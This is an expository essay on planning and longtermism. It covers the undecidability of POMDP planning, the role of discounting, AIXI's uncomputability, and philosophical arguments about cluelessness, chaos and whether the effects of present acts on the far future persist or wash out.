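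In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if there is no last step, no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable process, whether some policy has an expected value above a given threshold. Yes-or-no problems that no algorithm answers correctly in every case are called undecidable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

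The connection between planning and the halting problem is easiest to see for an agent that observes nothing. Its policy is a list of actions of any length. In a proof by Condon and Richard Lipton, the list is meant to record a run of a computer program, and the environment tests the record at random. The agent can beat the threshold only if some list correctly records the program running until it stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether any list beats the threshold would therefore solve the halting problem.

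The answer depends on how the agent adds up its rewards. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of doing so. Its setting is more general than Madani, Hanks and Condon's because an adversary may choose the probabilities from a permitted range, but the following answers also hold for ordinary partially observable processes.

| What the agent maximises | Can an algorithm always decide whether some policy beats a threshold? | Can an algorithm always approximate the best value as closely as desired? |
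|---|---|---|
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Discounted reward over an endless life | No | Yes |
| Undiscounted total over an endless life | No | No |
| Long-run average reward | No | No |

According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, the average is the relevant measure in many applications, so the last row matters in practice. Some special cases are easier. If every step has a cost and the agent must be certain of eventually reaching a goal, an algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost without discounting. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) describes another class of problems in which an algorithm can decide whether any policy reaches the goal.

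An undecidable problem may also have a method that can confirm when the answer is yes, but not always when it is no. Suppose an agent wants to avoid disaster forever with a probability of at least 95 percent. No algorithm can always tell whether this is possible. But *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that if any policy achieves it, some policy with finite memory does too. We could therefore test every policy with one bit of memory, then every policy with two, and so on. If a safe enough policy exists, the candidates will include one at some finite stage. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and we may never find out that there is none.

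### What discounting buys

An agent that discounts can approximate the value of an endless future because the later part of that future can matter only so much. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first N steps is worth at most

γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + … = γᴺ/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 917 add less than 0.01 to an option's value, on a scale that runs up to 100. An agent that knows its environment and can compute the probabilities in it can therefore ignore those rewards and still know the value of each option to within 0.01. If one option's computed value is higher by more than 0.01, that option is better. If the difference is smaller, choosing the option that seems better loses the agent at most 0.01 in value.

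Discounting makes the problem computable, but the calculation may still be too long to carry out. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4⁹¹⁷ histories, or about 10⁵⁵². If the agent can instead see which of 1,000 states the world is in, it can work backwards from step 917 with fewer than 2 billion simple operations, which a computer can do in seconds.

A more patient agent has to look further ahead. The same precision takes 66 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, 11,508 steps with a factor of 0.999 and about 138,000 steps with a factor of 0.9999. With a factor of 1, which treats all dates equally as Ramsey recommended, no finite number of steps guarantees this precision.

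Someone who agrees with Ramsey might still discount for the risk that nobody will be alive to benefit. If that risk is at least 1 percent a year whatever anybody does, a benefit k years away has a weight of at most 0.99ᵏ, and the agent can cut off its calculation as before. But if the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the yearly risk is zero, every future year keeps a weight of at least 0.01, and no cut-off is safe.

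Other weights with a finite sum also allow a cut-off. Under Hutter's weights of 1/t², everything after step 100 adds at most 0.01 to the total calculated at the start of the agent's life. But the agent becomes more farsighted as it ages, so it has more and more to compute. At step 1,000, it has to look ahead to about step 100,000 to cover 99 percent of the remaining weight.

### Comparing two interventions

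A later online essay uses undecidability to make a stronger objection than Kinney's. The question is whether an algorithm could decide which of two interventions is better, even if the agent knew all the probabilities perfectly. An intervention determines what the agent does first, and the agent then follows the best available policy.

The essay proves that comparing two interventions is at least as hard as deciding whether a policy can beat a threshold. For any planning problem with a discount factor of 0.9, we can ask whether the best policy is worth more than 10. We construct a new problem in which the agent first chooses between entering the original problem and receiving 1 unit at every step forever. The steady income is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so entering is better exactly if the original problem is worth more than 10. An algorithm that could always compare two interventions could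 therefore answer every threshold question, which no algorithm can do.

This argument works, but the essay cites the wrong version of the theorem to support it. The cited threshold result covers total reward without discounting, or with a discount factor approaching 1, but the steady income has a finite value only because the agent discounts. We could instead cite Madani, Hanks and Condon, who proved that the threshold problem is undecidable for discounted rewards too. Or we could drop the discounting and replace the steady income with a single payment of 10.

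The result is much less damaging if the agent discounts. The agent can then calculate the value of both interventions more and more precisely by looking further ahead. If one is better, however slightly, the calculation will eventually show it. If the two are exactly equal, the calculation never ends, but then it doesn't matter which the agent chooses. Without discounting, the agent has no such guarantee, because an intervention that is behind after a million steps may still overtake the other.

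The essay also argues that rules of thumb can't justify a claim that one intervention is better than another. Suppose a rule of thumb gives one intervention a value of 9 and another a value of 7. If each figure could be wrong by 1.5, the second may be better. To rule this out, we would need a guarantee that the errors are small, and the essay cites two theorems from Lusena and colleagues to show how hard that is to get. The first is that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a nearly best policy for every agent without memory, whether rewards are discounted or averaged. The second is that no algorithm, fast or slow, can approximate the best average reward for agents that observe nothing.

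Neither theorem rules out a guarantee in a particular case with discounting. Lusena and colleagues explain that an exact algorithm can check when its policy is within a chosen distance of the best, and stop then. The algorithm might take far too long, but we can find out only by running it.

One reader of the essay suggested that the world may be unstable only for a while and then settle into a lasting state, in which case the agent needs to plan only until then. The essay's author replied that this doesn't give the agent a deadline, because people's choices affect when the world settles and in what state. But the agent can plan without a deadline. Suppose that each year the world has at least a 2 percent chance of settling, whatever anyone does. The chance that it is still unsettled after 500 years is then less than 1 in 20,000, so a 500-year plan will be nearly as good as an endless one,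 provided that the agent can put a value on each lasting state. The author doubts that it can, since this may require predicting how an AI system will behave, and no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program. However, people can prove how some programs will behave.

The essay's argument applies as broadly as Kinney's. In its model, handing out malaria nets is a first step followed by the best policy from then on, so comparing nets with anything else also involves the whole future. When a reader asked what could justify a choice better than longtermism does, the author admitted to not knowing but still considered malaria nets sensible.

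### An agent that must learn its environment

All of these results assume that the agent knows how its environment works. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies an ideal agent that has to learn this. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It initially gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, though every environment gets some. It revises these weights as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

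No program can compute what AIXI would do. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to generate an environment that predicts each of AIXI's actions. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI assigns this environment some initial weight, say one in a million. In this environment, AIXI would eventually learn to expect less than a millionth of the maximum from its own policy. But doing something else would be worth at least a millionth of the maximum, because it has at least that chance of being rewarded forever. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program correctly predicts its actions.

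Some things that no program can compute are still *limit computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of answers that get as close as we like to the right one, although we may never know how close they are. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and such a tie is hard to recognise even though it is easy to choose between the actions. The other reason is that the usual definition ignores rewards in any future that comes to an end. When they change the definition to count these rewards, and accept a policy whose value is within a small distance of the best, the resulting agent is limit computable.

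If an agent knows its environment, however, a nearly best policy is computable whenever the probabilities and the discount weights are. Leike and Hutter prove this by cutting off the far future, as in the example with 917 steps. Nearly best behaviour is therefore uncomputable because the agent must allow for every possible environment, and not because of the endless future alone.

### When limited computation breaks plans

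An agent with limited computing power might look only a fixed number of steps ahead each time it acts. Whatever its values are, it will then choose like the constant-horizon discounter that never collects its reward. Limited computation can therefore make an agent drop its plans even if its values alone never would.

Suppose an agent will live for 20 days and cares equally about all of them. A bill of 10 units is due on day 3. The agent can pay 1 unit to postpone the bill by a day, but only once a day and only when the bill is at least two days away. It can compute the consequences of its actions for today and the next two days.

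On day 1, the agent can either pay 10 on day 3 or pay 1 now to move the bill to day 4. It pays the 1 and plans to pay nothing on days 2 and 3. But on day 2, its calculation includes day 4, so it sees the bill again and pays another 1. It does the same every day until day 18, when it moves the bill to day 21, after the end of its life. In total, it pays 18 to avoid a bill of 10.

If the agent had kept to its first plan, it would have spent 1 unit on day 1 and 10 on day 4, or 11 in total. This would have saved it 7 units, even though the plan was a mistake. If the agent had computed the consequences better, it would have saved 8 units.

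The agent is inconsistent even though each new calculation teaches it something. It already knew on day 1 that putting off the bill would make it due on day 4, but it hadn't worked out what that would cost. A step-by-step search would have to cover all 20 days to find the full cost, but the agent could also find it through a little general reasoning, by noticing that tomorrow's choice will look exactly like today's.

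The agent would also let the bill fall due if it always calculated as far as day 20. Or it could keep its short calculation and add an estimate of how good or bad its situation will be at the end. It would then count an unpaid bill as a loss of 10, whatever the due date, and would see no point in paying to move it. Chess programs commonly estimate the strength of a position this way when they stop looking ahead. But the method depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which in an open-ended problem has to account for everything the agent couldn't compute.

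Lattimore and Hutter's bound on regret implies that an agent that discounts steeply loses little by looking only a short way ahead. A patient agent with the same computing power may lose much more.

### Standards and procedures

Longtermists, like others who judge acts by their consequences, can reply that they are describing what makes an act right, not how to decide what to do. The shortest route through 1,000 towns is a clear idea, although finding it is NP-hard. A delivery company instead uses a method that usually gives short routes, and the aim of keeping routes short still explains why that method is a good one. Kinney's test is too strict, because it would rule out this aim as a guide for the company's drivers on the grounds that nobody can efficiently find the shortest route in every case.

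The comparison also reveals a weakness in the reply. Anyone can measure two routes and see which is shorter, so the company can test its method. In chess, nobody can calculate the best opening move, but players can learn which rules of thumb win by playing thousands of games. People who try to improve the far future will never see how it turns out, let alone compare thousands of versions of it. A standard of rightness can be correct even if nobody can tell which rules of thumb satisfy it, but it would then be little help in making decisions.

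Leike and Hutter propose an intermediate requirement, that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Maximising an undiscounted total can meet this requirement when the environment is known, the total is finite and no reward is negative. The agent can calculate the best total for the first 100 steps, then the first 1,000, then the first 10,000, and these figures will rise towards the true value. But it never learns how far they still have to rise, so it can't tell from this calculation when to stop and act.

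The essay on comparing interventions objects to claims that the mathematics proves one intervention better than another, but not to using expected value as a private rule of thumb. It recommends saying only that a particular rule of thumb favours an intervention. A longtermist can accept this advice, but would then need evidence that the rule of thumb tends to favour acts whose long-run consequences are better.

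## Could the far future be foreseen with unlimited computing power?

A computer with unlimited speed and memory could run even very slow algorithms, but it would still need facts. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, imagines someone who has only an ordinary person's means but knows the exact chance of every consequence of every act. This person could have a huge influence on the far future, for instance by writing a book of instructions for the people who matter most, with enough new discoveries and accurate predictions to convince them. So if we can't reliably improve the far future, the reason is more likely to be ignorance than lack of power to affect it.

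### Do the effects of an act fade?

Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, held that to prove an act is a duty, we would have to know everything it will affect "throughout an infinite future", and the same for every alternative, which nobody knows. He observed that sensible people ignore forecasts more than a few centuries ahead, and are usually content with a balance of good over some years, months or days. That is reasonable only if later effects are unlikely to reverse that balance. Moore suggested that effects spread out and weaken until they make only trifling differences. He did not claim to have proved this, but he thought that without some assumption like it, we could not call any act even probably right.

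In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that small differences can grow into large ones. To repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather, he typed in numbers from a printout, which had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one at first, but after a couple of simulated months the two looked completely different. The simulation had no randomness, but it was so sensitive to its starting point that a tiny error eventually ruined the forecast.

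More computing power can't remove an error in the measurements. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold, which takes about 20 days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only another 20 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the largest error we can tolerate.

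Some things remain predictable despite this kind of sensitivity, called chaos. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Tarsney treats it only as a possibility that human societies are chaotic in the ways that matter here, and Lorenz's work doesn't show that they are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts get close to chance about five years ahead, which he attributes to chaos. But Tarsney notes that they were still significantly better than chance, and nobody has comparable data on forecasts over centuries.

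### Small acts and future people

Human reproduction gives small acts large effects even if societies are not chaotic. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly delays both of them and the people they meet. If any of those people conceive a child that day, a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that the resulting child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the woman.

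In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this fact against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he argues that many of the most important acts, and very many minor ones, help determine who exists later, and that their consequences then spread in ways nobody can trace. The foreseeable consequences, on this argument, are a tiny fraction of the total.

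Greaves explains that the unforeseen good and bad effects of an act probably don't cancel out. Suppose that an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to make the world 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than the alternative would. Their total will on average be about 80 units from zero, or about 800 with a million effects. If the act's foreseeable effect is a gain of 1 unit, the chance that an act with 10,000 unforeseen effects makes the world better overall is only about 50.4 percent.

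Greaves replies that the unforeseen effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the old woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, by an equally plausible route. If we give both stories the same probability, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value, and helping is better by exactly the 1 unit we can foresee. The forum post *consequentialism and cluelessness* adds that saving a life matters just as much whether it is a small or large share of the total.

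Lenman had anticipated this reply. It relies on a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to expect one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied without limits. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if we divide them into ten colours, it is a tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, since we rely on one whenever we give heads and tails equal chances for an unfamiliar coin. She thinks the two stories about the dictator are a clear case for such a version because they match in every detail.

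### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks a harder problem remains when the possibilities do not match. We may have some reason to expect one act's indirect effects to be much better than another's, a different reason to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two reasons. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is giving malaria nets to families. Charity evaluators count the children's lives that nets save, but each child who survives also adds to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children. Lower child mortality may also lead parents to have fewer children, and foreign aid may lead governments to provide less health care. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they are not symmetrical.

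*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If Greaves is right about the distinction, Lenman's argument applies to large projects with a known tendency to change society, but not to ordinary kindness to strangers.

One way to model complex cluelessness is to give the agent several sets of probabilities instead of one. Buying nets might then be 10 units better than the alternative by one set and 4 units worse by another. A permissive rule allows either option because neither is better by every set, while a strict rule forbids both because each is worse by some set. Under a third rule, there is no definite answer about which option is permissible. Greaves finds this rule more promising because it might explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. But she notes that choosing a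 job or a degree has the same structure, and most people make those choices without much distress.

Like the owner who can't compare the painting with a violin, an agent under the permissive rule must remember what it has turned down, or it could lose out over a series of choices.

Unlimited computing power would help a clueless agent only if the answer could be inferred from its evidence. The agent could work out everything that follows from current fertility data and still not know how governments will behave in 2300.

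### A billion years ahead

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) offers three arguments that we should give no weight to how our acts will affect the world more than a billion years from now.

The first version supposes that the universe never ends. Random fluctuations will then eventually produce new galaxies, and faint traces of what we do today will affect events in them. Giving a million dollars to charity will have infinitely many good and bad effects, and so will burning down a neighbour's house. The total value of each act has the form m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Even a 0.1 percent chance that the universe is like this makes the expected value undefined. Geometric discounting would solve the problem if there is a limit to how much good or harm can happen in any period. Without discounting, the problem affects every choice made by comparing total consequences,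 even a choice between two acts whose foreseeable effects end tomorrow. It is therefore an objection to adding up undiscounted consequences forever, but gives no special reason to prefer near-term projects.

In the second version, Schwitzgebel allows a cut-off before infinity but denies that we know which acts would help in a billion years. He supports this with stories that reverse the usual conclusions. Suppose a planet with people and other thriving species is worth X a year, one with only the other species is worth X/100, and one that people ruined while destroying themselves is worth X/200. If people will ruin the planet in 10,000 years, the next billion years are worth about 5 million X. If they peacefully die out now, those years are worth 10 million X. But with these numbers, survival has the higher expected value if people have more than about a 0.5 percent chance of lasting the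 whole billion years. Schwitzgebel replies that if people died out, a wiser species might evolve from dolphins or bonobos.

In another of his stories, a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent a century. Humanity's chance of surviving the next 10,000 years is then 14.0 percent with the war and 13.3 percent without it. He tells these stories to show that they are easy to invent and that we have no good way to test them, not to recommend extinction or war.

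In the third version, Schwitzgebel grants that we can tell which acts would help, but argues that their effects almost certainly won't last. If a good effect has a 50 percent chance of washing out each century, the chance that it survives a billion years is one in 2 to the power of 10 million. He also tries more optimistic numbers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the next 10,000 years lead to a safe and stable civilisation, after which good effects have only a 1 percent chance of washing out every million years. The chance that they last a billion years is still less than one in 2 million.

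These calculations assume that we know the rate at which effects fade. If we don't, the slowest possible rate comes to dominate the average, just as the lowest possible risk does for an agent that doesn't know its risk of death. Whether the far future matters then depends on how confident we can be that no effects last.

Weak forecasts can also act like a discount rate over shorter periods. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, illustrates this with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before making a forecast, the agent thinks an act is as likely to be good as bad, and its uncertainty about the act's value has variance V. Its forecast has an error with variance E. If both follow a normal distribution, its best estimate is the forecast multiplied by

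D = 1/(1 + E/V).

If E is nine times V, a forecast benefit of 100 should count as only 10. If E grows in proportion to the delay k, D equals 1/(1 + κk), the hyperbolic formula. This agent cares about all dates equally but trusts its distant forecasts less. It may change its choice as a date gets closer, which is consistent if the only reason is that its forecasts have improved.

### What nobody knows yet

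The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, even in principle. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will later discover, since knowing it now would mean having already discovered it. A computer with unlimited power might make the next century's discoveries today, but revealing them would change the history it was predicting.

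Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, uses Popper's argument to criticize longtermism. The researcher Max Daniel had objected that scientists predict the climate of 2100, and that forecasts about advanced AI differ from climate forecasts only in degree. Masrani answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. A child who grows a foot a year for two years won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. But the climate of 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, which new inventions could change, so climate forecasts need assumptions about trends too.

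Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions. Much of what longtermists want to do is compatible with those limits. For example, a doctor who vaccinates a child can make the child likely to live longer without being able to predict the child's life.

### States that last

Longtermists respond to all these arguments by claiming that some effects don't fade. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The wind keeps rolling the ball around, but if the ball falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is such a hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. We can therefore predict one important difference between a world where people survive this century and one where they don't, even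 if we know almost nothing else about either.

Their main example is a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids, which might halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. They assume a 0.1 percent chance that humanity will last a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future people. The system would then save an expected 50 million lives, at $400 each.

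Thorstad argues that lasting effects are rare, while accepting that asteroids may be an exception. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least damaged areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have claimed lasting effects for some events, such as the African slave trade and the introduction of the plough, but many of these findings are disputed.

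Even the case for searching for asteroids depends heavily on the numbers used. Thorstad discusses a $70 million survey that found about 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He estimates that it cost $7 per future life, using a low figure of 10 trillion future people and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. But this seems to leave out how rare impacts are. At his rate of one every 6,000 centuries, the cost is about $42,000 per life, whereas the best health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. With his higher estimates of the future population, the survey costs far less per life than the charities.

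### How long must a difference last?

Tarsney's model shows how persistent a difference must be. A donor can spend $1 million on public health, for an expected gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Tarsney counts only the benefits of the second option that come after the first thousand years, and values them at

p × ∫₀ᵀ v(t)·e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance that civilisation survives the first thousand years, v(t) is how much better the world is at time t with a civilisation than without one, and T is when life becomes impossible. The rate of events that would cancel this difference, such as a later catastrophe or the rise of a new civilisation to replace an extinct one, is r. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t. It has the same form as geometric discounting, but Tarsney gives a year of life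 the same value whenever it comes.

He chooses cautious numbers. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chances by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that Earth keeps supporting 6 billion years of healthy life annually. In one version of the model, people never leave the solar system. In the other, they spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

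| Yearly rate of cancelling events (r) | People stay near Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |

Reducing extinction risk is the better choice if r is below about 1 in 7,400 when people settle other stars, or below about 1 in 83 million when they don't. These thresholds depend on the cautious inputs. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as today, an r of 0.6 percent a year would be low enough even without settling other stars.

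Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. This combination has a probability of one in a million, but it makes reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as valuable as the health spending. The donor is then relying on a chance of about 2 in 100 quintillion that the money will make a difference in such a future. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives if we simply maximise expected value, but he is uneasy that it may depend on such tiny probabilities.

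The model also assumes that a surviving civilisation will be better than none. If civilisations drift between good and terrible conditions, one could survive without its survival remaining valuable. Tarsney thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the good and bad possibilities balanced almost exactly, but he considers the worry worth investigating.

Tarsney and Schwitzgebel disagree less than they seem to. If r is 1 in 100,000, almost all the value of reducing extinction risk comes within a million years, and the chance that the difference lasts a billion years is practically zero. One can therefore accept Schwitzgebel's third version and still give great weight to the next million years.

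### What should a long-lived agent do now?

Moore would tell the agent to choose the act with the best balance of effects over the next few years. Masrani would tell it to work on present suffering instead of neglecting it for a future nobody can predict. Greaves's reply to Lenman implies that the agent can do everyday good without worrying about remote effects, but when it faces complex cluelessness, it must choose without adequate grounds or look for better evidence.

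Schwitzgebel advises making modest guesses about the next thousand years and ignoring the billion-year future, even as a tie-breaker. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024), he compares considering the billion-year future to reading a horoscope after making a careful decision. If the horoscope agrees, it changes nothing, and if it disagrees, it probably makes the decision worse. Longtermists he spoke to answered that people can use such guesses if they discount them heavily. In theory they are right, since information never harms an agent that gives it the correct weight. But Schwitzgebel doubts that people who have spent time on a factor can give it the tiny weight it deserves.

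Tarsney's model gives more value to reducing the risk of extinction than to reforming institutions, because later people can more easily undo a reform or achieve it without our help. Schwitzgebel supports much of the same work for its effects over the next thousand years. In the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives governments good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophes. Thorstad would ask for evidence in each case that the effects will last and that we can tell whether they will be good. He adds that there may be projects of great long-term value that no one has thought of.

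Greaves and colleagues also suggest paying for research into long-run effects, or investing money until a good opportunity comes. Both suit an agent that will live long enough to use what it learns. But its later selves must still want to spend the money on the original purpose, and must be willing to spend it at some point. If the fund keeps growing and the agent always expects to know more next year, it may never spend anything.
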